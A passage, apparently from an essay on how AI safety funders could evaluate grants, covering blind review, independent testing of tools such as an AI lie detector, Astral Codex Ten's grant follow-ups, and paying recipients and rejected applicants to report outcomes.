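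This bias would shrink if outsiders rated finished work with the names removed, although experts will still recognise some of the work. For technical tools, a funder can rely less on opinion. A team that claims to have built a lie detector for AI models could give it to an independent tester, who would try it on models the team has never seen. The result would depend much less on who built the tool. But such tests can't assess policy work or most theory, and a tool that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones. People who disagree about whether current methods will keep working would also disagree about whether the tool was a success.

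Astral Codex Ten's published follow-up of its grants, mostly outside AI safety, illustrates the practical difficulties. Scott Alexander asked his first cohort for three-year updates, and six of the first 24 projects on his list sent none. He had not noticed that one project he funded was replicating psychology papers and had finished eleven attempts, nine of them successful. He could not assess a biotechnology project because the only evaluator he trusted to understand it had started a competing company.

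Another grant helped someone interview for a professorship, and that person now leads AI safety research at a good university. The applicant might have got the job without the grant, so this apparent success may not be due to it. Only a comparison with similar applicants who received no grant could show how often such grants change the outcome.

A funder could get more replies by paying for them. It could hold back 5% of each grant until the recipient submits a final report, which would be $1,500 on a $30,000 grant. Rejected applicants have less reason to help, but they could be paid too. Offering each of grantmaking.ai's 548 unsuccessful applicants $100 to fill in a short form two years later would cost at most $54,800, about a twentieth of what the round gave away.
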